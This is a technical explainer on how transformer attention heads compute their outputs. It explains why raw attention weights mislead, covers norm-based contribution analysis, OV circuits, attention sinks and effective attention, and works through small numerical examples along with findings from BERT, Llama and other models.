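# From value-weighted attention scores to OV-circuit analysis of attention heads

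## What does an attention head compute, and why do its weights say too little about it?

An attention head is the component of a transformer that carries information from one position in a text to another. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced them for machine translation. For each position, a head assigns an attention weight between 0 and 1 to every position it can draw on, and these weights sum to 1. Anyone with access to a model can print the weights as a grid, with one row and one column per token. The paper showed such weights in its appendix and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. Many researchers went on to treat a large weight on a word as a sign that the model had used it, but others disputed that.

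An attention weight gives the share of a head's attention that a position receives. It doesn't measure what the head takes from that position or how this affects the model's prediction. Since about 2020, researchers have developed several ways to study both. They multiply each weight by the length of the vector that the head moves, study the fixed matrix that turns a source into an output (the OV circuit), project that output onto the model's scores for the next word, or follow it through later components. All of these methods start from the equation for a single head's output.

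### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into these tokens, and it can split the same word differently depending on where the word appears. In an example from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), " Ralph" with a space before it is one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph is split into "R" and "alph". Many models also put a special token that contains no word at the start of every text, called START or BOS ("beginning of sequence").

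The model then looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. The original transformer used vectors of 512 numbers, and large models now use thousands. Each position then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which passes up through the layers. A layer consists of several attention heads side by side, followed by an MLP (a small feedforward network made of a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix). GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Every head and every MLP takes in the current vector and adds its output back to it. The vector after the last layer is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs at that position.

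The MLP handles each position separately, so only the attention heads move information between positions. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "Mary" also contains information that earlier heads moved there from other positions, so a weight on that position is no longer exactly a weight on the word.

Layer normalisation complicates the sum a little. In modern models it comes before each attention layer and each MLP. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that early transformers normalised after each block instead, and that some newer ones, such as Meta's Llama 2, skip subtracting the mean. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant,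 which Elhage and colleagues fold into the matrices of the component that follows. The division remains, and it multiplies the whole vector at a position by a single number that varies across positions and texts.

At the last position the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the vector is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. A softmax then exponentiates all the logits and divides by their total, which gives probabilities. Only differences between logits matter here: if the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 1, the model gives "Mary" about 2.7 times the probability. And since the final vector is a sum and $W_U$ is linear, each logit is a sum too, with one term for each head, each MLP and the embedding. (GPT-2 small applies one more layer normalisation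 before $W_U$, so the terms also share a scale factor that depends on all of them.)

### One head, step by step

Write $x_j$ for the vector that a head receives at position $j$, after any normalisation, and let the head produce its output at position $i$. Three learned matrices turn the incoming vectors into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j .$$

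All three are much shorter than the residual stream. In the original transformer they have 64 entries against its 512.

The head compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$. The comparison is a dot product, which gives a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ because dot products of long vectors get large. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients nearly vanish and training stalls. Elhage and colleagues leave the divisor out of their formula, which is harmless because $W_Q$ can absorb the constant.

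A softmax over the scores yields the attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}} .$$

Suppose a head has three positions to draw on, with scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which total 10, so the weights are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Adding 5 to every score would leave the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A position can therefore get 0.70 because its key matches the query well, or because all the other keys match the query worse. The weights of one head for all pairs of positions in a text form its attention pattern $A$, a table whose rows each sum to 1. In a language model that writes from left to right, the entries above the diagonal are zero because no position can draw on later ones. In models that process a whole sentence or image at once, the sum runs over all positions.

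Two steps remain. The head averages the values with the attention weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ brings the average back to the width of the residual stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

In the textbook description, Vaswani and colleagues concatenate the averages from all heads in a layer into one vector and multiply it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the result is exactly the same if the matrix is split into one block per head, each head's average is multiplied by its own block, and the outputs are added. The sum makes it possible to study one head at a time, though the concatenated version runs faster on hardware.

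Since $W_O$ is linear, it can move inside the sum:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} f_j, \qquad f_j = W_O W_V x_j .$$

The transformed vector $f_j$ is the output the head would produce at position $i$ if it attended only to position $j$. If the values have a bias $b_V$, then $f_j = W_O (W_V x_j + b_V)$.

Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so the matrix that acts first stands on the right. Much of the literature writes vectors as rows, which reverses the order, so the same product reads $x_j W_V W_O$. Vaswani and colleagues, Ferrando and colleagues, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, all use rows. The computation is identical, but the switch still confuses people. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes covering both conventions, warn that mathematicians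 will find the row version confusing.

### A weight is one factor of two

Each term of the last equation is the product of a number, the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and a transformed vector $f_j$. The weight depends on the destination, the source and, through the softmax, every competing source, while the vector depends only on the source. Neither determines the other, because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the weight while $W_V$ and $W_O$ produce the vector. Ranking sources by their weights therefore assumes that all the $f_j$ matter equally, which nothing in the equation supports. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a source with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its transformed vector is close to zero, and a source with a small weight can dominate the output if its vector is long.

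The same problem appears in a head small enough to check by hand. It has a three-dimensional residual stream, no biases and no layer normalisation. Its names come from a sentence that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used to study GPT-2 small: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". At the final "to", the small head attends to only three sources.

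| Source | Attention weight $\alpha$ | Transformed vector $f$ | Contribution $\alpha f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 0.70 | (0.1, 0, 0) | (0.07, 0, 0) |
| Mary | 0.20 | (2, 0, 0) | (0.40, 0, 0) |
| John | 0.10 | (0, 1, 4) | (0, 0.10, 0.40) |
| Head output | | | (0.47, 0.10, 0.40) |

The unembedding row of "Mary" is (1, 0, 0) and that of "John" is (0, 1, 0). The logit of "Mary" therefore depends only on the first coordinate of the stream, and the logit of "John" only on the second. The head adds 0.47 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.10 to the logit of "John".

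START has the largest attention weight, more than twice that of the two names combined. But if START's vector were zero, the head would still add 0.40 to the logit of "Mary".

Real heads often attend heavily to tokens that contribute little, as in the START example. The softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, even when no position holds anything the head can use. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads then attend to certain tokens by default, and that these tokens have small value vectors. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), calls such tokens attention sinks and reports across many studies that they receive heavy attention but have much smaller values than other tokens. The survey also describes a modification that tests whether the softmax constraint explains this pattern. Adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax lets the weights sum to less than 1, and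 with this change the first token's share of attention fell from 65% to 3.3%. This is about what one would expect if most of that attention had gone there because the head had nothing more useful to attend to.

### What a weight leaves open

The head moves 0.07 from START and 0.40 from Mary, even though Mary has less than a third of START's weight. The attention pattern alone does not give these amounts, and Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show how badly it can mislead in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. They trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In the first, a head had to output nothing for some tokens and reproduce its input for the others. In the second, a two-layer model had to add the content of one chosen token to every position. Both tasks produced sinks that look alike on an attention map, but the sink's value vector shrank to almost nothing on the first task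 and stayed as long as those of ordinary tokens on the second.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2-G, a large pretrained vision transformer, which processes image patches instead of words. Sinks in its early and middle layers had values less than a fifth as long as the baseline. Many sinks in its deeper layers had values of normal length and sent nearly the same vector to every position. Setting a sink's value to zero hardly changed the model's final representations for the first group but changed them noticeably for the second. This is good evidence that one attention pattern can go with two different computations. But it comes from image models, so it doesn't establish how often language models have sinks of the second kind.

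The amount a head writes to the residual stream is a single number, so it leaves out the direction of the write. The small head writes along the first coordinate when it attends to Mary, and mostly along the third when it attends to John. Two sources with equal weights and equally long vectors could even write in opposite directions and cancel, making the output zero despite two substantial weights in the attention pattern.

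The evidence is mixed on whether the vector a head writes when it attends to a sink affects the model's output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, three openly available language models, and measured the drop in performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing heads that attend mostly to the start token made hardly any difference. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because earlier studies reviewed by Ferrando and colleagues removed a large share of a model's heads without much harm, so removing any single head usually makes little difference. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that, in language models that also take in sound and images, the small vector from the sink acts as a bias shared by every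 position, and that turning the heads' outputs at other positions towards its direction improved performance. A short vector can apparently still matter if later parts of the model are sensitive to its direction.

The reverse can also happen. Most of what the small head takes from John, 0.40, goes into the third coordinate. Neither name's logit depends on that coordinate, so this part changes the choice between the names only if a later head or MLP uses it.

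## How does weighting attention by vector norms work, and what did it reveal?

Weighting attention by vector norms grew out of a puzzle about BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole text at once instead of from left to right. It learned to guess masked words and to judge whether one passage follows another. Its inputs also contain special tokens, [CLS] at the start and [SEP] after each passage. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens through the base version of the model, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. Each segment contains two [SEP] tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given the two together about 1/64.

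Clark and colleagues first considered that [SEP] might collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If so, heads should attend broadly over the passage when they update [SEP], but more than 90% of their attention at that position went to [SEP] tokens. Head 10 in layer 8 attends to the verb when the current word is the verb's direct object, and mostly to [SEP] when the current word isn't a noun. So perhaps heads instead attend to [SEP] as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, when their function doesn't apply to the current word.

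They then measured how sensitive the model's loss (its error on the masked words) is to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] become very small. Making a weight on [SEP] slightly larger or smaller therefore hardly changes BERT's predictions. The equation for a head's output shows where such a gradient comes from. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the head's output at position $i$, then

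$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f_j .$$

The weight doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a very short transformed vector $f_j$ gives a small gradient however large the weight is. The gradient is also small if $g_i$ is short or perpendicular to $f_j$. The derivative holds all other weights fixed, whereas a head that reduces its attention to [SEP] must increase its attention to other tokens. Clark and colleagues computed gradients without changing any attention weights, so their result is narrower than the claim that attention to [SEP] doesn't matter.

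The finding came during a debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. Kobayashi and colleagues cite two 2019 papers from that debate, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* and Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation*. They asked a narrower question that has an exact answer: how large a vector does each source add to the output of one head? The answer can't settle the wider debate, because a head's output is still several steps away from a prediction, but it can show whether [SEP] gets a lot of attention and contributes little to that output.

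### The length of a contribution

The head's output is a sum of terms $\alpha_{ij} f_j$, and Kobayashi and colleagues measure each term by its ordinary Euclidean length. Since a weight is never negative, it comes out of the norm:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f_j \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert f_j \rVert .$$

They call the ranking of sources by this number norm-based analysis, and the ranking by $\alpha_{ij}$ alone weight-based analysis. For the small head, the two rankings are exact opposites:

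| Source | $\alpha$ | $\lVert f \rVert$ | $\alpha \lVert f \rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Mary | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| John | 0.10 | 4.12 | 0.41 |

Each number is exactly how far the head's output would move if we deleted that source's term and left everything else unchanged. By the triangle inequality, the output can't be longer than the sum of these numbers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by diffusion, uses this limit to explain the no-op, in which a head leaves the residual stream almost unchanged because it puts most of its attention on tokens with very short vectors and so can't write much. The output can also be shorter than the limit. In the small head, the lengths sum to 0.88 but the output has length 0.63, because John's vector points in a different direction from the other two and lengths don't measure direction.

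How much difference the norms make depends on how widely the lengths of the $f_j$ vary in a trained model.

In the same year, Brunner and colleagues (2020) proposed another correction to raw weights, "effective attention", which removes any part of the attention pattern that has no influence on the head's output. Such a part exists when the transformed vectors are linearly dependent, because some weighted combinations of them then sum to zero. A BERT head has 64-dimensional values, so its transformed vectors span at most 64 dimensions, and they are usually independent when the text has fewer than 64 tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues accordingly found that effective attention equals raw attention on short inputs. Effective attention also keeps the full weight of a token whose vector is tiny but independent of the others, whereas weighting by the norm scales that token down at any text length.

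### What the norms showed in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues recorded $\alpha$ and $\lVert f \rVert$ in all 144 heads of BERT-base, using 992 sequences released by Clark and colleagues. Each sequence contained two Wikipedia paragraphs, and the sequences averaged 122 tokens. To measure how much the vector lengths varied, they divided the standard deviation by the mean for each head. This coefficient of variation averaged 0.22, so a typical vector was between 0.78 and 1.22 times as long as the head's average. In the most variable head, the fourth in layer 2, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

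Most of this variation comes from the head's matrices. The incoming vectors $x_j$ had a coefficient of variation of only 0.12, since BERT normalises them at the end of the previous layer. The map $W_O W_V$ stretches some directions more than others. In the sampled heads, the largest stretch was at least 1.8 times the smallest. Two inputs of equal length can therefore leave the head with quite different lengths if they point in different directions.

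A variation of 22% would make little difference if it fell at random across tokens, but it was concentrated where the weights were largest. [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops had very large weights, as Clark and colleagues had reported, and their contributions $\alpha \lVert f \rVert$ were generally small. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was -0.69 for [SEP], -0.34 for [CLS] and -0.25 for commas and full stops. For all other tokens it was -0.06, which is practically nothing. (An appendix describes the second quantity as the length after weighting, so there is some doubt about exactly what these figures relate. Separate head-by-head plots use the unweighted length and show the same opposition for [SEP].)

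The -0.69 correlation must come from differences between heads, layers, texts and the two [SEP] tokens. A head can't shrink a token's vector as it raises the weight, because $f_j$ depends only on the source. Within one head and one text, a given [SEP] token has the same transformed vector for every position that attends to it. The head-by-head plots suggest that differences between heads account for much of the correlation. Heads that put a lot of weight on [SEP] tend to have matrices that turn it into a short vector. This is what one would expect if training had made [SEP] a place where those heads can put attention without writing much, and it explains the small gradients from the equation above. I think this is good evidence for the no-op idea in BERT, though it concerns only how much a head writes and leaves open what a small write does later.

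Kobayashi and colleagues also compared vector length with word frequency, rebuilding BERT's training data to count the words and ranking them from most to least frequent. Averaged over all heads, the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its transformed vector was 0.75, so rarer words have longer vectors. The correlation with attention weight was only 0.06. Special tokens and punctuation don't account for the result, although full stops and commas rank second and third in frequency and [SEP] ranks 28th. Without them, the correlation with length was still 0.69, while the correlation with weight rose to 0.28. Common words such as "the" therefore contribute less to the heads' output mainly because their vectors are short, and looking only at the attention pattern would miss most of the effect.

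*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, says that weighting attention by norms reduces the apparent attention to special tokens and gives a more intuitive picture, but that most of the important heads still don't have patterns a person could interpret.

### A test against word alignments

Translation comes closer than BERT to providing an independent record of which tokens a head should draw on, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer on the proceedings of the European Parliament. The part that writes the translation has six layers with four heads each. These heads attend to the German sentence, so the German token with the largest weight, or the largest norm, serves as a guess at the matching word. The researchers scored the guesses by alignment error rate, where lower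 is better, and averaged the scores over five training runs.

When the model has just read its own "a" and is about to write "student", a head might attend to "ein", which matches the word just read, or to "Schüler", which matches the word to come. Earlier layers tend to attend to the match for the word just read and later layers to the match for the next word, so the study scored both.

| Alignment error rate | By weight | By norm |
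|---|---|---|
| Word just read, best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Word just read, mean of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Word to come, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Word to come, mean of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Word just read, layer with the largest norms | | 25.0 |
| Word to come, layer with the largest norms | | 83.0 |

Norms did better in every comparison. For the word just read, the norms of the best layer gave fewer errors than the word-alignment program fast_align (28.4) but more than another such program, GIZA++ (21.0). The 4.8-point gap between norms and weights is modest compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviation 3.7 for weights and 1.5 for norms). A second model with eight heads per layer showed a larger gap, 26.3 for norms against 38.7 for weights. Most of the improvement seems to come from the end-of-sentence token, this model's counterpart of [SEP]. It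 receives large weights but has short vectors, so it often has the largest weight and rarely the largest norm.

Finding the best layer requires the human alignments. Picking the layer with the largest average norm doesn't, but it worked well only for the word just read. The chosen layer had an error of 25.0 on that word, as low as the best layer's, but 83.0 on the word to come, worse than the average layer's. Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason for future work, but it may be fairly simple. A layer's average norm doesn't depend on which English word we score it against, so the rule picks the same layer both times. That layer tracks the word just read, so it will nearly always be wrong about the next one.

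The two methods also differ in how they combine heads. To get one score per layer, the weight-based method adds up the weights of all heads, so every head counts equally. The norm-based method adds up the heads' vectors and takes the length of the sum, so a head that writes long vectors counts for more. Part of the improvement could come from this reweighting of heads, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of replacing weights with norms.

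### Three measures under similar names

Adding the heads first gives a different measure from the one for a single head, and a third version stops before the output matrix. Papers use similar names for all of them, often "value-weighted attention", so it's worth checking which one a result rests on:

- $\alpha_{ij} \lVert v_j \rVert$ uses the value vector, before $W_O$. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, work with this one.
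- $\alpha_{ij} \lVert f_j \rVert$ uses the transformed vector, after $W_O$. This is Kobayashi and colleagues' measure for a single head.
- $\lVert \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h_j \rVert$ adds what all heads $h$ in a layer take from source $j$ before measuring the length. Two heads that write opposite vectors from the same source can cancel in this version.

The value vector is the cheapest to use because it is short and the model computes it anyway. Its length, however, depends on an arbitrary choice. Take any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size, and replace $W_V$ by $M W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O M^{-1}$. The values change from $v_j$ to $M v_j$, but the transformed vectors do not:

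$$f'_j = (W_O M^{-1})(M W_V)\, x_j = W_O W_V x_j = f_j .$$

The attention weights also stay the same, because they don't depend on $W_V$ or $W_O$. The new model gives the same output for every input, and only the lengths of its value vectors differ.

To see how this can affect a ranking, suppose the small head's values are (0.1, 0) for START, (2, 0) for Mary and (0, 1) for John. Its output matrix turns a value $(a, b)$ into $(a, b, 4b)$, which gives the transformed vectors we already have. Now let $W_V$ multiply the second entry by 10 and $W_O$ divide it by 10. John's value becomes (0, 10).

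| Source | $\alpha \lVert v \rVert$ before | $\alpha \lVert v \rVert$ after | $\alpha \lVert f \rVert$ before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Mary | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| John | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

Mary contributes four times as much as John in the first column and less than half as much in the second, although the head behaves the same way in both. But the values of START and Mary are parallel, so the ratio between their lengths is the same for any $M$. Training doesn't choose $M$ at random, and value norms in real models may still be informative, but a result that relies on them needs to be checked with $f_j$.

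Biases raise a subtler issue. If the values have a bias $b_V$, each transformed vector contains the same extra piece $W_O b_V$. The attention weights sum to 1, so

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \left( W_O W_V x_j + W_O b_V \right) = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j + W_O b_V .$$

The head adds $W_O b_V$ at every position, whatever its attention pattern. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the bias that BERT adds after the output matrix, arguing that a fixed vector doesn't affect how tokens interact. The same argument applies to the value bias, but they keep it inside $f_j$, so each source's norm includes a share of it proportional to that source's attention weight. If the small head had a bias with $W_O b_V$ equal to (0.1, 0, 0), START's transformed vector would consist entirely of that bias, and none of its 0.07 contribution would come from the token.

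The value bias should be left out when measuring what a head takes from a token. Testing whether a head writes nothing when it attends only to [SEP] has to include the bias, because the residual stream receives the total. If that total is close to zero in a head with a sizeable bias, the part from [SEP] must be cancelling the bias. Meta's Llama models and some others have no value bias, so the two versions are the same for them.

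### Attention sinks in decoder models

BERT is an encoder, while most current language models are decoders, which generate text from left to right. In decoders, the first token usually takes the role that [SEP] has in BERT. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues found that the first token draws heavy attention in many heads of Llama 3.1 8B and that its transformed vectors are much shorter on average than those of other tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of the median token in the same head, in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The median ratio of the first length to the second was between 0.05 and 0.30 in every model. They measured $v_j$, so the rescaling problem applies in principle, but Guo and colleagues included the output matrix and also found shorter vectors, so an artefact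 is unlikely.

Guo and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a one-layer transformer with a single head. Most characters in its training text followed simple statistics of which character comes after which, but each of three "trigger" characters was followed by a copy of the character before it. The MLP learned the statistics and the head learned the copying. The head attended to the preceding position at trigger characters and to the start token, which had the shortest vector, everywhere else. They call the head active in the first case and dormant in the second. A head in Llama 2 7B is similarly active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text.

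During training, heavy attention and short vectors reinforce each other. *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) analyses this cycle through the gradient of the loss with respect to a source's value. If $u_i$ is the gradient with respect to the weighted average of values at position $i$, the gradient for $v_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, u_i .$$

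A token that many positions attend to receives gradients from all of them. If the head's output isn't useful at those positions, training shrinks the token's value vector. Attending to the token then does less harm, so its attention weights grow further. Guo and colleagues saw the start token's value vector shrink steadily during the training of OLMo 7B, an openly documented language model, as their theory of the toy task predicts. In the toy task, replacing the softmax with a function that lets all weights be zero removed both the heavy attention and the short value vectors. *Attention Sink in Transformers* still lists as open problems the details of this mutual reinforcement and how value norms become so small.

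Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how so many heads can treat the same token this way. In Llama and Qwen models, one or two early MLPs write enormous numbers into a few coordinates of the sink's residual stream, and late layers cancel them. In between, each attention layer normalises its input by dividing the vector by its length. If one coordinate is 1,000 and the others are around 1, the division shrinks the others to almost zero. The sink's input to a head is therefore nearly constant, and the head's matrices can be trained to produce a suitable output from it, such as a vector close to zero. The huge activations aren't strictly necessary for this. Sun and colleagues could suppress them by changing the normalisation while the sinks remained, and they could also suppress the sinks. Neither change made the model worse at language modelling.

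So far this resembles BERT's no-op, but a sink with a vector of zero still does something. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) sets the first token's value to zero and rewrites the head's output. Call the sink's weight $\alpha_{i0}$ and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1, $\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} / (1 - \alpha_{i0})$. Then

$$h_i = (1 - \alpha_{i0}) \sum_{j \ge 1} \tilde\alpha_{ij} f_j .$$

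The sum is what the head would write if the sink didn't exist, and the factor in front scales it. In the small head, Mary and John would get weights of 2/3 and 1/3 without START, and the output would be (1.33, 0.33, 1.33). START gets 0.70 of the attention, so the factor is 0.30 and the output drops to (0.40, 0.10, 0.40), plus the 0.07 that START contributes. Deleting START's vector changes the output by 0.07, but removing START from the softmax more than triples what the head moves from the two names.

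Norm-based analysis assigns START 0.07 but doesn't measure this second effect, because it takes the attention weights as given and doesn't compute what they would be without a competing token. The gradients of Clark and colleagues have the same gap. Both measures can correctly show that [SEP] contributes almost nothing, but the attention it receives may still matter a great deal. Fesser and colleagues tested the difference on attention sinks with short value vectors in pretrained vision transformers. Replacing a sink's value with another sink's had as little effect as setting it to zero, but removing the attention to the sink was disruptive, and so was giving the sink an ordinary token's value.

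They also prove how short the sink's vector has to be. Suppose a sink gets at least $1 - \epsilon$ of the attention, no vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens together can supply at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so the sink's own part can't exceed $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$, and its vector satisfies

$$\lVert f_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon} .$$

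If 99% of the attention is on the sink, the longest vector has norm 1 and the output norm is at most 0.01, the sink's vector can have a norm of at most about 0.02. With 70% on the sink and an output norm of at most 0.1, the limit is 0.57, which is hardly a restriction. A head with moderate attention on the sink can produce a small output only if all the vectors are short or they cancel one another. A no-op therefore requires the sink's vector to have a small norm only when almost all the attention is on the sink.

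*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) compares the attention a token gets with its share of the attention layer's output, using a measure that takes both the length and the direction of $f_j$ into account. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token gets 70.8% of attention on average but contributes 14.2% of the output. In the 1B model, the figures are 63.2% and 24.3%. (The table repeats the 8B figures for a 3B model, which looks like a copying error.) Over all tokens, attention weights alone account for 5.5% of the variance in these output shares, while attention weights times relative vector lengths account for 48.9%. Without the first token, the figures are 44.9% and 57.9%, so much of the improvement from using norms comes from correcting for the attention sink at the first token.

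Even after weighting by vector norm, the attention sink can still have the largest $\alpha \lVert v \rVert$. If the first token receives a weight of 0.9 and its vector is a fifth as long as the others, its product is 0.18 times their length, while no other token's can exceed 0.1 times that length. Mudarisov and colleagues recorded, for every head, which source most often had the largest product. It was the first token in about half the heads of Gemma 7B and 60% of those in Llama 3.2 1B. In Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, neither the first token nor the current one predominated in the largest group of heads, which made up between half and three quarters of the total.

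Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested whether norms predict which tokens matter to a model's predictions. They ranked tokens by different measures, set the transformed vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, ranking by $\alpha \lVert f \rVert$ identified the important tokens better than ranking by weight, and a measure that also includes direction did better still. This test supports norm weighting more strongly than the alignment test does, because it intervenes on the model itself. However, it protected the sinks from removal. When they dropped that protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately.

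The collapse suggests that sinks do affect the model's output, and a gentler experiment supports this. Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled down the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B without changing the attention weights within each layer. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, whereas shrinking a harmless remainder should have made no difference or even helped. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed single heads with little harm, which is consistent with this result because small effects in hundreds of heads can add up. The sink's vectors in Llama are short and point slightly against those of the other tokens, so they subtract from what the head would otherwise write.

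## What does the norm of a contribution leave out?

A norm gives the length of one contribution, but not its direction, its size relative to the vector the head adds it to, or whether other contributions cancel it. The norms of the small head's contributions sum to more than the norm of its output, and the gap can be much wider. If the only two sources contribute (3, 0, 0) and (-3, 0, 0), each contribution has norm 3, but the head's output is zero. Norms are therefore not shares of the output, although a heat map makes them look like shares.

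### Contributions that cancel

Effective attention, the rival to norms mentioned earlier, deals with cancellation by correcting the weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, put the transformed vectors of a text into a matrix $T$ with one row per token, so that the head's outputs are $AT$. If a row of numbers $n$ satisfies $nT = 0$, adding $n$ to a row of $A$ changes the weights but not the output. In BERT, a text of 128 tokens has at least 64 independent directions of this kind. The new weights must also be positive and sum to 1. Fixing the sum removes at most one direction, and since a softmax never gives zero, a small enough step keeps every weight positive. So for any text longer than 65 tokens, infinitely many valid attention patterns give the same output.

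Effective attention is what remains of a row of $A$ after subtracting its projection onto these directions. Suppose the two opposite contributions come from weights of 0.5 and vectors (6, 0, 0) and (-6, 0, 0). Then $n = (1, 1)$, and the row (0.5, 0.5) lies entirely along it, so both tokens have an effective weight of zero. In the small head, the vectors of START and Mary are parallel, and 20 times START's vector minus Mary's is zero. The weights (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) become about (0.01, 0.23, 0.10), which give the same output. START loses nearly all its weight because a slight increase in Mary's weight makes up for it.

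Brunner and colleagues found that this correction removes the peak in attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers, which agrees with the norms. But effective weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a projection that preserves both the output and the sum of each row. This reverses the result for the small head, because no other weights that sum to 1 give the same output, so START keeps its 0.70. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative pattern only if the head's own query and key computation could produce it. How much attention has "no effect" therefore depends on which alternatives we allow, and I don't think the mathematics settles which ones we should.

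### The stream is longer than the head's output

The small head writes a vector of length 0.63 into the residual stream at "to". If the stream already has length 5 there, the head's vector makes up about 11% of the two lengths combined. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2021) measured this kind of ratio in BERT and the related model RoBERTa, whose attention blocks add the heads' outputs to the stream and then normalise the sum.

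Normalisation looks like an obstacle because it isn't linear, but it splits exactly once the total is known. If the incoming vector is $y = \sum_j y_j$, then

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta .$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the total's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned gain and bias, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and every part has the same divisor. For each position, the study separately added up the parts from other positions and the parts from the position itself, including the stream. The context-mixing ratio is the norm of the first sum divided by the sum of both norms. The averages below come from the same 992 Wikipedia sequences as the 2020 norm study.

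| What the ratio includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms of the heads' contributions | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the stream counted as half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms, with the stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, with the stream and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

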